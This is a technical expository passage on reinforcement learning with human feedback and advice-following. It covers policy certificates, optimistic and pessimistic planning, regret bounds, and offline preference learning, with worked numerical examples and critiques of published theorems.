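To find the lowest value of this advice for θ between 0.564 and 0.836, the recursion begins with the follow-up. Following the advice is better there, so the recursion uses the lower end, 0.564, and the new treatment is worth only 0.11. The established treatment is worth 0.5, so following the advice at the first choice does harm, and the recursion uses the upper end, 0.836. This gives a lower value of 0.18. Using the opposite end at each step gives an upper value of 0.44.

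If the doctor has the same adherence level θ for both decisions, the true range is narrower, 0.28 to 0.40. The recursion's bounds are still valid in that case, but they are wider than necessary. They also allow for a doctor who usually accepts the new treatment and often rejects the follow-up, which is possible when θ differs between situations.

### Certificates for the current policy

The difference between the upper and lower values at the start of an episode bounds the policy's suboptimality. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, proposed that a learning algorithm report such a bound before each episode, along with a bound on the return, so that people can intervene if the guaranteed quality is too low. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that a developer deploy the current policy only once the suboptimality bound falls below a chosen tolerance,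 and collect more data until then.

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, compute certificates for systems that must learn all the next-state probabilities. At each step, their upper recursion adds a bonus for uncertainty and their lower recursion subtracts it. Both keep the result between zero and the largest reward still available. In the adherence model, where the rest of the dynamics are known, the interval for θ replaces the bonus. When their algorithm has several tasks to learn, it trains on the one with the largest certificate, so the certificate also shows where more data would help most.

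The lower function has to bound the value of the policy that the planner will use. Dann, Mansour and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm, EULER, requires only a lower bound on the *best* policy's value, which is not enough for a certificate. Suppose silence is certain to earn 6.5 and advice earns something between 1 and 7. The best policy is then worth between 6.5 and 7, a gap of 0.5. But an optimistic planner gives the advice, which could earn 1, or 5.5 less than silence. The correct certificate is 7 − 1 = 6.

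A certificate can greatly overstate the shortfall. In the running one-step example, advice earns 10 if the person follows it, silence earns 6.5, and θ lies between 0.564 and 0.836. The certificate for giving the advice is 8.36 − 5.64, or about 2.7. The largest possible shortfall is 6.5 − 5.64, or 0.86, which occurs if θ is 0.564. The certificate is larger because it compares the best policy at a high θ with the current policy at a low θ, even though both policies face the same θ.

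For the same reason, a planner may identify the best advice long before its certificate is small. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, with a single adherence level θ, the best advice changes at only finitely many values of θ. In the one-step example, it changes once, at θ = 0.65. If people keep following the advice 70% of the time, a Hoeffding interval excludes 0.65 after about 740 answers. Giving the advice is then the right choice, unless the interval is one of the few that miss the true adherence level. The certificate is still 1.0 at that point.

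Compounding also increases the number of answers needed to shrink a certificate to a given size. At the same 70% rate, reaching a certificate of 0.5 takes about 1,100 answers in the separate task and 2,900 in the chain task.

The definition in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* requires a certificate to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ at a given episode. A developer who uses certificates to decide when to proceed chooses the episode based on the data, so the certificates must be correct at all episodes simultaneously with that probability. Dann, Mansour and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee for their certificates, and time-uniform intervals for θ would provide it in the adherence model.

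### Does higher adherence always raise the value?

Chen and colleagues' algorithm computes the best policy with every θ at its upper bound, without checking which end of the interval to use, and treats the resulting value as an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. This relies on a monotonicity result, which states that raising the adherence level for any situation and piece of advice never lowers the best policy's value.

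The proof shows that the machine can make a more compliant person behave exactly like a less compliant one by sometimes staying silent. Suppose the best policy for the lower adherence level, θ₂, gives a certain piece of advice. With a person whose level is θ₁, the machine gives that advice with probability

q = (θ₂ − b)/(θ₁ − b)

and stays silent otherwise. The person then takes the recommended action with probability qθ₁ + (1 − q)b, which equals θ₂. The other actions keep their usual proportions, so their probabilities match as well.

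For the player with b = 0.2, suppose θ₁ = 0.7 and θ₂ = 0.5. If the machine gives the advice 60% of the time under θ₁, the player goes sharply up with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Doing this in every situation gives the same value as the best policy for θ₂. The best policy for θ₁ is at least as good, and it can be deterministic, because in a task with finitely many steps some deterministic policy always matches the best random one.

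The formula for q makes sense only if θ₂ is at least b, which means that advice never makes people less likely to take the recommended action. Chen and colleagues state this assumption in the proof in an appendix, but not in the proposition itself. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the assumption holds automatically because people who don't follow the advice act out of habit and still take the recommended action with probability b.

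The result fails for people who react against advice. Suppose a person chooses between A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0, and picks each half the time without advice. If the machine recommends either one, the person takes it with probability 0.1. The best policy is to recommend B, so that the person chooses A with probability 0.9. If both adherence levels rise to 0.3, the best policy still recommends B, but its expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

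The algorithm would never find this policy. It starts with every θ at 1, so it assigns a value of 0 to recommending B. It recommends A until the data show that people rarely take it, then stays silent and earns 0.5 per episode. Silence produces no data on how people respond to advice, so the estimate for B stays at 1 and the system falls 0.4 short of the best policy in every later episode. The recursion that checks both ends avoids this problem. It starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for B and, because following is worse than ignoring, uses the lower end and tries recommending B.

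A developer can test the assumption by comparing how often people take an action with and without a recommendation. In the Flappy Bird experiments, the simulated players seem to have a fixed choice in each situation. For that choice, b is 1 while θ is 0.9 or 0.7, so the assumption fails and the formula for the other actions divides by zero. This is probably harmless there, since the machine never needs to recommend an action the player is certain to take anyway.

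Even when the assumption holds, monotonicity applies only if the advice is optimal for each adherence level. A fixed policy that recommends bad actions does more harm the more often people follow it. The doctor example shows that advice designed for perfect adherence can have the same flaw. As θ rises from 0 to 0.475, the value of the advice falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and it exceeds 0.5 only when θ is above 0.95. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which such advice does arbitrarily worse than no advice.

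The losses in their simulations were smaller. In a machine-maintenance task where the operator's habit is never to repair, advice designed for perfect adherence was still the best available when the adherence level θ was 0.88 or more. At low adherence levels, this advice lost up to 13% of the achievable return.

Setting every θ to its lower end therefore does not always give the lowest value of a given policy. In the doctor example it gives 0.28, but the value would be 0.18 if the doctor accepted the new treatment with probability 0.836 and the follow-up with probability 0.564.

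## What does planning with the upper bounds guarantee?

An optimistic planner computes the policy with the highest upper value, uses it for one episode, updates its bounds and plans again. If all the bounds hold, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most the gap between its own upper value and true value. Each episode also adds data about the situations that caused this gap. The total regret over T episodes therefore grows roughly like √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

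### From upper bounds to a limit on the shortfall

Suppose that the confidence set contains the true model in every episode, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. In episode t, the planner searches over all policies and all models in the set for the pair with the highest value, U. The best policy paired with the true model is one of the candidates, so U cannot be lower than the best policy's true value, V*:

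U ≥ V*.

Let V be the true value of the policy that the planner picks. Subtracting it from both sides gives

V* − V ≤ U − V.

Nobody can compute the left side, because it involves the unknown best policy. The right side compares two values of the *same* policy, one under the favourable model and one under the true model. The simulation lemma writes this difference as a sum along the path that the policy really takes. In the adherence model, with tildes for the favourable model,

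U − V = Σ E[ (θ̃ − θ)(F̃ − Ĩ) ].

θ̃ and θ lie in the same interval, so they differ by at most twice its width, w. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, following and ignoring the advice differ in value by at most H. The shortfall is therefore at most 2H times the expected sum of the widths along the path.

The only widths in this bound are those for advice the planner gives. If the planner used point estimates, the bound would also have to cover the error in its estimated value of the best policy, which may lead to situations with no data.

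In the running example, advice is worth 10θ and silence 6.5. If θ is 0.7, the person refuses the first time with probability 0.3. After that refusal, a planner that uses the point estimate puts θ at 0 and stays silent in every later episode, losing 0.5 each time, whereas the optimistic planner keeps giving the advice.

If θ is 0.6, the advice is worth only 6, and the optimistic planner is the one that loses 0.5 per episode. It keeps giving the advice until its upper bound on θ falls below 0.65. With the time-uniform interval and an observed share of 0.6, that takes about 1,300 episodes, over which the planner loses about 660 in total. After that it stays silent and loses nothing more.

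### Why the widths add up to √T

After n answers, a counting interval is about c/√n wide, where c depends on δ. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, so the widths add up to at most 20c over 100 uses of one piece of advice and at most 200c over 10,000 uses.

If m combinations of state and advice are used N times in all, the total is largest, at about 2c√(mN), when the uses are spread evenly. Since N is at most HT, the regret is at most about 4Hc√(mHT). This bound uses counts from the paths that occurred, but the shortfall depends on the *expected* widths along the path. The difference has mean zero given the past, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits its running total to another term that grows like √T.

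The √T bound is for the worst-case value of θ. If θ is 0.64 in the running example, giving advice loses only 0.1 per episode, but the planner needs about 42,000 episodes to detect the loss. By then it has lost about 4,200, six times as much as at θ = 0.6. For any T, the total loss is largest when the loss per episode is just too small to detect in T episodes.

The constants matter too. For Flappy Bird, with its 420 combinations and 20 steps, the bound falls below the largest possible loss, 20 per game, only after about 1.6 million games.

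When answers share a model with d features, adding up the widths requires a different method, because the same situation may never occur twice. Chatterji and colleagues use a standard result often called the *elliptical potential lemma*. Let M be λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over the past episodes, where x is an episode's list of features, of length at most 1. The width for a new episode is β√(xᵀM⁻¹x), where β is the radius of the ellipsoid. Adding the new episode to the data multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x, so for a given β, episodes with larger widths increase the determinant by a larger factor.

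The determinant cannot rise indefinitely. It starts at λ^d and is at most (λ + T/d)^d after T episodes. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that u ≤ 2 ln(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, gives, for λ ≥ 1,

Σ xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/(λd)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is then at most √(2dT ln(1 + T/(λd))). With two features and λ = 1, this bound is 40 after 100 episodes and 584 after 10,000, so the bound on the average width falls from 0.40β to 0.058β. If every situation has its own feature, xᵀM⁻¹x is 1/(n + λ) and the lemma gives the counting result up to a logarithmic factor.

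### Learning whether people follow advice

Chen and colleagues apply the argument to advice. Their algorithm, UCB-AD, is given the environment and the person's habits and learns only θ. Where the monotonicity result holds, the algorithm can set every θ to its upper bound, so it needs just one ordinary planning computation per episode.

The paper's theorem bounds the number of episodes in which the policy falls more than ε short of the best, rather than the total loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number is at most of order H²S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper compares this with H³S²A/ε² for a generic algorithm that learns a model of the environment and H⁴SA/ε² for one that estimates values directly.

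UCB-AD saves the factor of H by pooling data across steps. A person's habits and the effects of actions may change from step to step, so the generic model-based algorithm has to treat the same state at two steps as two states. The adherence level is the same at every step, so UCB-AD can count the answers from all steps together. This advantage disappears in Flappy Bird because the bird can reach each cell at only one step.

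The proof gives a sharper result than the theorem because it lets us replace one factor of S with the largest number of states that can follow any given state, which is 3 in Flappy Bird. At ε = 1, or one star per game, this lowers H²S²A from 23.5 million to about 500,000, before constants and logarithms.

For the test, Chen and colleagues simulated a greedy player, who goes for stars in the next column, and a safe one, who avoids walls in the next column. Both followed advice with probability 0.9, or 0.7 if it was the aggressive "Up-Up". With each player, UCB-AD had lower regret than both EULER, which is a generic algorithm, and Chen and colleagues' other algorithm, which explores first and plans afterwards. EULER had to learn next-state probabilities that UCB-AD could compute, so part of UCB-AD's lead over EULER came from having that information at the start.

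In another run, UCB-AD had lower regret when θ was 0.8 everywhere than when it was 0.4. Chen and colleagues explain that people who follow advice more often rely less on their own poor habits. The algorithm probably also benefits from starting with every θ set to 1, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.4. The simulated players matched the model exactly, with a fixed θ and independent responses, so the test provides little evidence about real players.

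### Handing control to a human or a machine

A system can also learn how people act when it gives them no advice. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, consider a car that either a human or a machine can drive. At each step, a switching policy decides who is in control, and that driver chooses the action. The objective penalizes bad outcomes on the road, and it can also penalize human effort and each change of driver.

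The UCRL2-MC algorithm keeps one confidence set for each driver's behaviour in each state and another for the effect of each action on the road. Since the aim is to minimise cost, the optimistic planner computes the *lowest* cost that the sets allow. It can do this by backward recursion, shifting as much probability as the sets permit towards the lowest-cost outcomes at every step.

The sets for the drivers are wide. Each one limits the sum of the absolute errors in the action probabilities, and that sum can never exceed 2. In the simulated road described below, the limit at δ = 0.05 is 1.25 after 1,000 episodes and 100 observations of a driver in one state. If the driver steered left in 70 of those 100 cases, the set includes every probability of steering left from about 0.07 to 1.

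The regret of UCRL2-MC, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues built on the generic algorithm UCRL2, grows like √T. For one human and one machine, its regret bound is slightly worse than UCRL2's. UCRL2 learns only the combined effect of handing control to a driver, whereas UCRL2-MC learns the effect of each of the three possible actions. This helps when several teams share the same roads, because one team's data about the road also narrow the bounds for the others. Assuming equal constants and ignoring logarithms, UCRL2-MC's bound for the simulated road is about 26% higher than UCRL2's with one team and about 57% lower with ten.

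The experiments show the same pattern. The simulated road has three lanes with grass, stones and other cars, and each episode lasts ten steps. The machine had learned to drive on roads without other cars. The simulated human judged the next cells with some random error but coped better in traffic. Over 20,000 episodes with one team, UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 performed about equally well. UCRL2-MC learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to switch to the human as traffic grew. With ten teams and 5,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC had much lower regret than UCRL2.

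The bound cannot explain these results. The bound for the single team is about 14.5 million even with its constants set to 1 and its logarithms dropped, while a car that hit another car at every step would incur a cost of 2 million. The theory also assumes that drivers behave the same way however often control switches between them, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge is often false for people.

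### Labels, comparisons and scores

When responses are evidence about reward, the planner adds its uncertainty to the estimated reward instead of to the dynamics. Chatterji and colleagues (2021) did this for episodes that each receive a single good/bad label. They assume that an episode with features φ is labeled "good" with probability σ(w·φ). Their planner adds the ellipsoid's width for φ to the estimated probability, caps the result at 1, and then adds a bonus for every step to cover errors in the learned next-state probabilities.

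The regret bound grows like √T, where T is the number of episodes, but its largest term also contains √(κd)·d³. Here d is the number of features and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function. With d = 10 and κ = 5, that term exceeds the largest possible regret until about 50 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

The method has to change when the feedback is a comparison, because running the optimistic policy twice and asking which episode was better would provide little information. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) instead keeps a set of candidate policies that no other policy beats by more than the uncertainty in the comparison. The planner then runs the two candidates whose difference in reward is most uncertain and asks for a preference.

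The proof parallels the one for optimism. If the bounds hold, the best policy is always in the candidate set. Any candidate's shortfall is at most twice the uncertainty in its comparison with the best policy, because the estimated shortfall is at most that uncertainty and the estimate is off by at most the same amount. The planner runs the most uncertain pair in the set, so the uncertainty in this comparison is no larger than that of the pair it ran. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these uncertainties, which gives regret of order κd√T when the dynamics are known. Pacchiano and colleagues also treat unknown dynamics, which add terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions.

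Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, dropped the assumption of a linear reward. Their preference function can be any member of a known class, provided that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. The uncertainty in a comparison is the largest disagreement between two functions in the confidence set. Regret, measured as the shortfall in win probability, grows like √T times a polynomial in the horizon and in a complexity measure based on the eluder dimension and the covering number. For logistic preferences, their bound on the eluder dimension contains the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest.

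Two 2025 papers examine how much richer feedback would help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues divide each episode into m equal segments and collect one good/bad label for each. If an episode has H steps and the largest reward per step is r, a segment's total reward can reach Hr/m. When this total is large, nearly all good segments get the same label. The regret bound therefore contains the factor e^(Hr/(2m)). In a task with 100 steps and r = 0.5, the factor is 7 × 10¹⁰ for one label per episode and 3.5 for 20 labels.

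Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size in the long run. In their simulations with that task, regret dropped steeply as m increased. This confirms the direction of the effect but not its size, because no policy in that task can lose more than 100 per episode, and the lower bound for a single label applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes. If people instead report the *sum* of the rewards in each segment, dividing the episode hardly changes the regret.

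*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the good/bad label with a score from 0 to K − 1. Each score has its own weights, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of those weights and the episode's features. The environment's dynamics are known. The algorithm adds the same bonus to every episode's estimated score and caps the result at K − 1. Apart from the effect of the cap, the bonus does not change which policy ranks highest, so it cannot steer the learner towards unfamiliar episodes.

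The regret theorem also guarantees nothing as printed, because its bound divides by λ, the smallest eigenvalue of a data covariance matrix, which is always zero. It is zero because adding the same vector to the weights of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the weights of one score would remove this ambiguity, but the theorem would still need a different λ. The current definition takes the minimum over all episodes, including the first, when the data consist of one episode and cannot cover several features.

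Elahi and colleagues nevertheless found that the method worked in a simulated grid where an agent collects coins and avoids a danger cell. Mixing random noise into the scores slowed the learning. They used a bonus of 10/√n in these tests. With K = 4, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theoretical bonus would have been at least 48,000 times as large.

The following table lists how each paper's stated regret bound grows over T episodes. The papers measure regret in different units, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods.

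| Feedback | Response model | Source of exploration | What regret adds up | Main growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per episode (Chatterji and colleagues) | Logistic in the episode's features | Ellipsoid width plus a bonus per step | Lost probability of "good" | √(κd)·d³·√T |
| Comparison of two episodes (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Logistic in the difference in features | Most uncertain pair of candidates | Average lost reward of the two policies | κd√T |
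| Comparison of two episodes (Chen, Zhong and colleagues) | Any function in a known class | Most uncertain pair of candidates | Lost win probability | Polynomial in complexity and H, times √T |
| One label per segment (Du and colleagues) | Logistic in the segment's total reward | Random noise in the reward | Lost reward | e^(Hr/(2m))·√T, times a polynomial |
| Score from 0 to K − 1 (Elahi and colleagues) | Softmax in the episode's features | Same bonus for every episode | Lost score | K·e^(8B)·√T/λ, with λ = 0 as defined |

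### When the optimistic policy is too hard to find

These guarantees assume that the planner can find the policy with the highest upper value. Backward recursion finds it quickly for adherence levels, but recursion over states alone fails for whole-episode labels because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose an episode's total reward before the last step is either −2 or 2, and the agent can stop, which adds nothing, or take a gamble that adds 2 or −2 with equal probability. Gambling raises the chance of a "good" label from 12% to 26% if the total is −2, but lowers it from 88% to 74% if the total is 2. The right choice depends on the earlier rewards even if the current state is the same, so the planner has to consider histories, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon.

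The uncertainty bonus causes a similar problem, since an ellipsoid's width for a whole episode is not the sum of its widths for the individual steps. Chatterji and colleagues make planning tractable by using that sum instead. The sum is never smaller than the true width, so the planner remains optimistic, but the bonus can be far too large. In the ten-turn conversation about accuracy and warmth, bounding each turn separately made the error bound ten times as wide.

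To limit the excess, the algorithm must collect data in every direction of feature space. It first builds a mixture of exploratory policies by repeatedly finding the least-covered direction and learning a policy that covers it. Later, it uses this mixture in episode t with probability t^(−1/3). About 15,000 of a million episodes are then purely exploratory, and the regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. The method also assumes that some policy can reach every direction of feature space and that the features of different steps do not overlap.

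Du and colleagues avoid the problem by maximizing the total reward instead of the probability of a label, and by replacing optimism with randomness. With this goal, the best action depends only on the current state and step. Their algorithm for segment labels uses *Thompson sampling*. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise in directions that the data cover poorly, and computes the best policy as if the noisy rewards were correct. The total noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so backward recursion works.

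The planner is then optimistic in only some episodes. If the standard deviation of the noise equals the width of the confidence interval, the best policy's noisy value is at least its true value with probability about 16%. This is frequent enough for the proof, which can bound the losses in the other episodes in terms of the optimistic ones, making the overall bound larger by a constant factor.

Dimension weakens the guarantee more. Random noise in d directions is about √d times as long as noise in one, so the estimated value of the chosen policy can be off by √d times the usual width. The theorem's bound therefore has an extra factor of √(SA), which is 6.7 for the nine states and five actions in the simulations. Accepting this factor makes every planning step fast, with regret that grows like √T.

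*Experimental design*, the statistical theory of choosing informative data in advance, can also reduce the need for optimism. For segment sums, Du and colleagues start with a mixture of policies that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance. This initial phase improves the regret bound for whole-episode sums by a factor of √H over earlier work. In the task they simulated, their formula requires this phase to last at least 69,000 episodes, but the whole simulation had 1,000, so it cannot have followed the formula. The later phase still uses an optimistic search that they call computationally inefficient.

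Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine randomness with experimental design for comparisons of whole episodes. They use the design to choose which pairs people compare, which reduces the number of comparisons needed.

### What happens in the early episodes

A regret bound limits the total loss but does not determine when the losses occur or who bears them. A bound of 1,000 allows 100 episodes that each lose 10, at any point in the sequence. UCB-AD's theorem limits the number of bad episodes, but it does not identify them either.

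An optimistic learner tends to do worst at the start, when its upper bounds are least realistic. UCB-AD begins with the advice that would be best for someone who always obeys. At an adherence level of 0.7, this advice is worth 0.175 less than no advice for the doctor who mishandles the new treatment's follow-up. The planner recommends the new treatment until its upper bound on adherence to the follow-up advice falls below 0.95. With a time-uniform interval and observed adherence of 0.7, that takes about 40 follow-ups. Because the doctor accepts the new treatment only 70% of the time, reaching 40 follow-ups takes about 57 patients, whose care is worse on average than the doctor's unaided care.

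This is consistent with the √T guarantee, because 57 losses of 0.175 add up to about 10, however many patients come later. A policy certificate would show the danger before the first patient, because with no data on adherence, the advice has an upper value of 0.55 and a lower value of −0.45, while silence is certain to be worth 0.5.

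## What does planning with the lower bounds guarantee?

A pessimistic planner computes a lower bound on the value of every policy and chooses the policy with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy by at most the uncertainty in that other policy's value. This guarantee matters most when the system can't collect more data.

### The option that won its only comparison

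Suppose a company has records of how often people preferred new answers to its current one. One new answer won 70 of its 100 comparisons, and another won its only comparison. A planner that uses the point estimates, 0.7 and 1, picks the second answer, while a pessimistic planner uses the Hoeffding lower bounds, 0.564 and 0, and picks the first.

With many options, this kind of luck is almost certain. Suppose the records contain 20 answers that people compared only once, each with a 40% chance of winning. In more than 99.99% of such datasets, at least one of them won its comparison. A planner that uses the estimates directly then returns an answer that wins 40% of the time. The pessimistic planner still picks the well-tested answer, because dividing δ = 0.05 among all 21 answers lowers that answer's bound only to 0.52, while the other bounds stay at 0.

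Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate two causes of a poor result: *intrinsic uncertainty*, where the data contain little information about the best policy, and *spurious correlation*, where an unrelated policy looks good in the data by chance. They split the shortfall into the estimation error along the best policy's path, the estimation error along the returned policy's path, and a term that cannot be positive if the planner maximises its own estimates. The error along the returned policy's path is the dangerous one because the planner picked that policy using the same data that produced the error. If every estimate is a valid lower bound, the returned policy is at least as good as estimated.

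### Only the comparator's width counts

The proof takes one line. Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy π and w(π) its width, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ, every V̂(π) is within w(π) of the true value V(π). The pessimistic planner returns the policy π̂ with the highest V̂ − w. Then for any other policy π, the *comparator*,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − w(π) ≥ V(π) − 2w(π).

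The first step holds because the lower bound on π̂ is valid, the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the third because V̂(π) is at most w(π) below V(π). The returned policy's width may be large, but it does not weaken the guarantee because the planner already subtracted it in the lower bound used in the first step.

Similar arguments apply to the other two ways of planning:

| The planner maximises | Shortfall from the comparator is at most |
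|---|---|
| The point estimate | The comparator's width plus the returned policy's width |
| The upper bound | Twice the returned policy's width |
| The lower bound | Twice the comparator's width |

With fixed data, the confidence intervals will not narrow, so an error bound that depends on their width under a good policy is better than one that depends on their width under whichever policy the planner picks.

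The comparator doesn't have to be the best policy. In the running example, silence is certain to earn 6.5, so the pessimistic planner does at least as well as that unless the interval for θ is wrong. But it stays silent even if θ is 0.7, and then it loses 0.5 in every episode.

In a task with several steps, the simulation lemma expresses the comparator's uncertainty as a sum over the situations that the comparator actually reaches. Pessimism can lose considerable value when errors compound. In the ten-step chain task, where the first refusal ends the episode, the value was 2.27 at θ = 0.7, but the lower value was 1.29. If an alternative were certain to earn 1.5, a pessimistic planner would take it and lose 0.77 in expected value.

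### A pessimistic bound for comparisons

Zhu and colleagues apply this argument to rewards learned from comparisons, using the ellipsoid around the estimated weights ŵ. Let x be the average features of a policy's answers, measured from the reference vector v. The lowest value that the ellipsoid allows for this policy is

ŵ·x − R·√(xᵀM⁻¹x),

where R is the ellipsoid's radius and M is the data covariance plus λI. The planner returns the policy for which this quantity is highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its suboptimality is at most

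2R·√(x*ᵀM⁻¹x*),

where x* is the value of x for the best policy. (The printed theorem leaves out the 2, which its proof includes.)

In the accuracy-and-warmth data, which include only 100 comparisons of warmth, an answer one unit more accurate than the reference has an estimated advantage of 0.41 and a lower bound of 0.31. An answer one unit warmer has an estimated advantage of 0.85 but a lower bound of −0.13. The pessimistic planner therefore chooses the more accurate answer, even though the warmer one has the higher estimate. If people kept preferring the warmer answer 70% of the time, the planner would switch to it once the data included about 330 comparisons of warmth.

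A pessimistic planner can still move somewhat in a poorly covered direction. Among answers that are one unit more accurate, the one with the highest lower bound is also about 0.17 units warmer. A little warmth adds more to the estimate than to the width, but a whole unit of warmth would reduce the lower bound to 0.27.

The width depends on the *average* features over all prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel. This makes the bound tighter but complicates planning, because the best answer to one prompt depends on the answers to the others.

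### Four answers and one misleading comparison

Zhu and colleagues' case in which the plain estimate fails, however many comparisons there are, has four possible answers:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the third feature is included only to make the weights sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between answers 1 and 2, and these reveal the second weight. The remaining comparison, between answers 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first weight.

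Answer 2 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, although it is much worse. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first weight becomes positive, which makes answer 1 look better than answer 4 and answer 2 look better than answer 3. The planner returns answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in value. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake.

The theorem states that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The printed proof covers only n above 500, but the result also holds for smaller n. With few comparisons, the limit on the length of the weights can force the first weight to be negative even though answer 2 won, but this happens at most about 2% of the time. The expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.26 for every n.

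The pessimistic planner avoids the trap because a single comparison leaves the first weight almost unconstrained, which gives answers 1 and 2 very low lower bounds. Answer 3 is the reference, so its value is exactly zero. Answer 4 differs from it only in the second feature, so the width of answer 4's interval shrinks like 1/√n. The planner returns answer 3, losing 0.1, until it has enough evidence that the second weight is positive. Gathering that evidence takes about 3,000 comparisons with a Hoeffding interval and the expected win rate of 52.5%.

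No method can do much better in general. Let Λ be a limit on √(x*ᵀΣ_D⁻¹x*), the factor that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with d features and enough comparisons, for every method there is a problem within that limit on which it loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). This matches the pessimistic bound up to constants. However, the weights in their construction have length at most 1, so the theorem does not settle whether the exponential growth of R with the range of rewards can be avoided.

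### Coverage relative to a reference policy

The factor √(x*ᵀM⁻¹x*) applies only to linear rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for any class of reward functions. Its algorithm builds a likelihood set of reward functions and returns the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy.

For a candidate reward function r, let e be its error in the reward difference between two episodes. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

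C = (average of e, comparator against reference) / √(average of e² in the data).

A large C means that some candidate fits the recorded comparisons well and is still badly wrong about the comparator. With linear rewards and the accuracy-and-warmth data, C is at most about 1 for an answer that is one unit more accurate than the reference, and about 10 for one that is one unit warmer. The theorem bounds the shortfall from the comparator by

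c·C·κ·√(ln(𝒩/δ)/n),

where c is a constant, κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function, and 𝒩 measures the size of the class, much as the covering number does. The number of comparisons needed grows with C², so covering the warmer answer takes 100 times as many.

If the comparator is the reference policy, C is zero. Every reward function gives the reference an advantage of zero over itself, so the highest worst-case advantage is at least zero. As long as the confidence set contains the true reward, the returned policy is at least as good as the reference, whatever the sample size. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that produced the data as the reference, so that the returned policy is no worse than that one.

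When people compare whole episodes, the data must cover whole episodes. Suppose a task has two steps with a choice between *a* and *b* at each, and the recorded episodes contain only "*a* then *b*" and "*b* then *a*". Each action appears in half the episodes at each step. But the two recorded episodes are equally good whether *a* earns 1 more than *b* at both steps or 1 less at both. No number of comparisons between them can distinguish these two cases, although the best policy is "*a* then *a*" in the first and "*b* then *b*" in the second. Any policy therefore earns at least 1 less than the best policy in at least one of the cases.

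Zhan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the reward is a sum over steps, it is not enough to bound the ratio between how often the comparator takes each action at each step and how often the data contain it. Bounding the same ratio for whole episodes is sufficient, but that ratio can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the data contain the comparator's action half the time at each of ten steps, independently, the ratio is 2 for each step and 1,024 for the whole episode.

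Their planner is also hard to compute exactly, because it must search over policies and reward functions together. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit the data poorly. If the environment's dynamics are unknown, the planner takes the worst case over them too, which adds a second term to the bound.

### From observed choices to a pessimistic plan

Sometimes the data contain no comparisons, only a record of what a person did. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from such a record and use a *dynamic discrete choice model*, which comes from econometrics. In this model, a person in state s takes action a with probability

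e^(Q(s, a)) / (sum of e^(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′).

Q(s, a) is the *action value*, the reward for taking action a in state s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The factor γ measures the person's foresight, from 0 for someone who considers only the immediate reward to 1 for someone who gives future rewards full weight. With two actions, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with action values in place of rewards.

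A two-step task can illustrate the method's four steps. The person first chooses between X and Y. Y ends the task, and X leads to a second choice, between A and B.

1. *Estimate the choice probabilities.* Suppose the person chooses X 80% of the time and A 70% of the time.
2. *Convert them to action values.* Choices reveal only differences, so Li and colleagues set the value of one action in each state to zero. With Y and B at zero, X has the value ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and A has the value ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.
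3. *Recover the rewards.* The second choice is worth 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.59 on average. With γ = 1, the reward for X is 1.39 − 0.59 = 0.79. With many states, a regression on known features does this subtraction.
4. *Plan pessimistically.* Working backwards from the last step, the planner adds each estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for features that the record covers poorly. It then takes the action with the highest result.

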